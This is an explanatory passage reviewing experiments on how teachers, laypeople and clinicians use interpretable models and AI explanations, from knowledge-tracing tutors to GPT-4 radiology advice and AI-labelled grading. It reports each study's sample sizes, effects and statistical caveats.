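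The stopping results are only a partial test of ability estimates. PFA stopped when its estimates for both skills passed 1.5, but BKT and DKT stopped when their predicted success was high enough. BKT's estimate of what the student knew therefore affected the decision only through the predictions BKT computes from it.

A tutor with no model could also have matched or beaten all three models by assigning task 4 six times and then stopping. With a slope of 1, a student who does task 4 six times masters both skills, even if they fail every time.

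### Twelve teachers

For the second experiment, Khalid and colleagues recruited 12 teachers from a university research institute, each with at least six months' teaching experience. Each taught nine simulated students, three with each model, without knowing which model was in use. The students were camels learning to travel in space, so that no teacher could rely on prior knowledge of the subject.

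The screen showed which skills each task trained, the student's past results, and the predicted chance of success on each task. It also showed a graph of the ability estimates for BKT and PFA, but not for DKT.

| Result | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tasks to mastery | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Median tasks before the teacher stopped | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Runs stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |
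| Usability score (out of 100) | about 60 | about 60 | about 50 |

Teachers using DKT brought students to mastery in half as many tasks as DKT did alone. They chose task 4, the best one, much more often than teachers using the other models did, although nothing on the screen recommended it. Teachers using BKT needed 8 tasks, compared with 6 for BKT alone, and they sometimes stopped too early, which BKT alone never did.

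The differences between models are small and uncertain. Each model had only 36 runs, so the early stops amount to about six, two and one runs. Students reached mastery faster with DKT than with BKT (p ≈ 0.047), but the test was one-sided, which means it checks for a difference in only one direction. The researchers had predicted the opposite direction, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09. The test also treats all runs as independent, though each teacher contributed three per model, and the researchers report about a dozen comparisons without correcting for their number. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DKT helps teachers more, and it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from ability estimates.

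The teachers' opinions of the models differed more clearly. Besides rating usability, they filled in a trust questionnaire, with one part on how well they understood the system and another on how well it performed. PFA scored significantly higher than DKT on both parts, while BKT did so only on understanding.

The graph was the only difference between the screens, so teachers may just have preferred having a graph. Scruggs and colleagues had already shown how to turn DKT's predictions into an estimate for each skill, and a graph of those estimates would have made the comparison fairer. All three models got fairly low usability scores, which Khalid and colleagues take as a sign that the screen itself needed work.

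They offer three explanations for the teachers' decisions:

- The graphs may have overloaded the teachers. But the teachers rated the screens with graphs as more usable, which suggests they didn't feel overloaded.
- The teachers may have trusted the graphs too much. BKT's graph tended to overstate mastery, which fits the early stops. It doesn't explain the choice of tasks, or why the same teachers didn't trust DKT's predictions too much.
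- The teachers may have misread the graphs and therefore chosen tasks 1 and 2 too often.

The third explanation seems the most plausible for the teachers' choice of tasks. If a graph shows that one skill is behind, a teacher will naturally assign the task that trains only that skill. In this simulation that was usually a mistake, because task 4 trained both skills at once. The researchers didn't test any of the three explanations, and the teachers in the experiment knew far less about these students than a schoolteacher knows about a class.

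### Transparent models and apartment prices

A much larger set of experiments had already found evidence of overload. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online and asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference in behaviour should come from how the researchers presented the model.

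In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their estimates, and the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

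The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

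The third experiment asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before showing them the model. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to the two-variable formula and the eight-variable black box, and this time those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting mistakes.

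The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the formula had been distracting participants from the apartment itself. Without a warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before. When the screen showed a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

These results make overload a more serious possibility for the 12 teachers than their usability ratings suggest, since people can like a display and still overlook something because of it. They also suggest two simple changes to a tutor's screen. Teachers could give their own judgement before seeing the graph, and the screen could flag students with unusual records.

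However, results from laypeople pricing apartments may not apply to teachers, and the finding about mistakes rests on very few apartments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a slight tendency in the other direction. People who saw a transparent model had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who saw a black box, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

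Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the formula useful, because they could read it to learn which apartments the model would get wrong. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern by reading their rules before any hospital relied on them. A readable model may help an analyst with a week to examine it more than a teacher with seven seconds to choose a task.

### Explanations for clinicians

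Several recent experiments have tested explanations on professionals doing tasks close to their usual work. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, first with an AI system's diagnosis and later with the same diagnosis plus the visual features behind it. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

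The gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain may come from practice or from having seen the images before. The researchers think memory played little part, citing studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen earlier.

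Explanations also helped in an experiment with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that using a transparent system to check finished work improved the marking by about 30% compared with a black box. This took longer, but seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

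Other experiments found that explanations changed attitudes more than decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues distinguish trust (an attitude towards a model) from reliance (how far the model influences what someone does). They asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. Adding explanations, which showed similar images from the training data, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could easily be due to chance.

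The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates, but had no significant effect on trust or reliance. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to rely on it more.

In this study, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved. But nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A school that tested an explanation on a few teachers might therefore learn little about how it would work for the rest.

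Two experiments from 2026 also found differences in clinicians' attitudes without significant differences in their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with the system's help but not significantly more accurate. The experiment compared the system with no AI at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners four kinds of explanation. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Their accuracy was above 95% even when the AI made more mistakes, which left little room for any format to help.

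A review of medical imaging research gives a more favourable picture. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But these counts are not weighted by study size or quality. One of the review's examples, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, also seems to combine the benefit of the AI's help with that of its explanations.

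### Noticing mistakes

Average accuracy can rise even if people are no better at catching errors, because they may follow good advice more often. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, separated these two effects. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was an old model by then. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

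| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Share of wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

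Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped doctors judge whether the advice was sound. The last column only partly supports this, because doctors followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the list, but about as many as with almost no explanation. Some of the gain may also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage was no longer significant in cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

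The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, but the list led them to follow more than twice as many wrong diagnoses as the other two. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors could easily have picked the list.

Other experiments also cast doubt on whether explanations protect people from bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased system's advice, given with explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, though the figure doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes a hiring task in which highlighting the parts of an application behind the AI's advice made people follow correct advice more often but did not protect them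 from incorrect advice.

Greater trust can make decisions worse. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. When the system displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. A BKT graph that shows a 0.96 probability of mastery might have a similar effect on a teacher, especially if the model tends to overestimate mastery.

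Lower trust doesn't reliably stop people from accepting incorrect recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

The same thing happened in an experiment on grading. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10 and asked them to grade it themselves. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. Every answer was already marked right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

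In one version the fair grade was 8. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 chose grades that were on average 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. Yet the teachers had a lower opinion of the AI grader than of the colleague. When the fair grade was 2, so that the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

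This experiment tested a label rather than an explanation, and a single grade is simpler than a record of practice. But a tutor that keeps a student on fractions after the student has learned them makes the same kind of harsh mistake, and a teacher would need much longer to check it than to count five answers.
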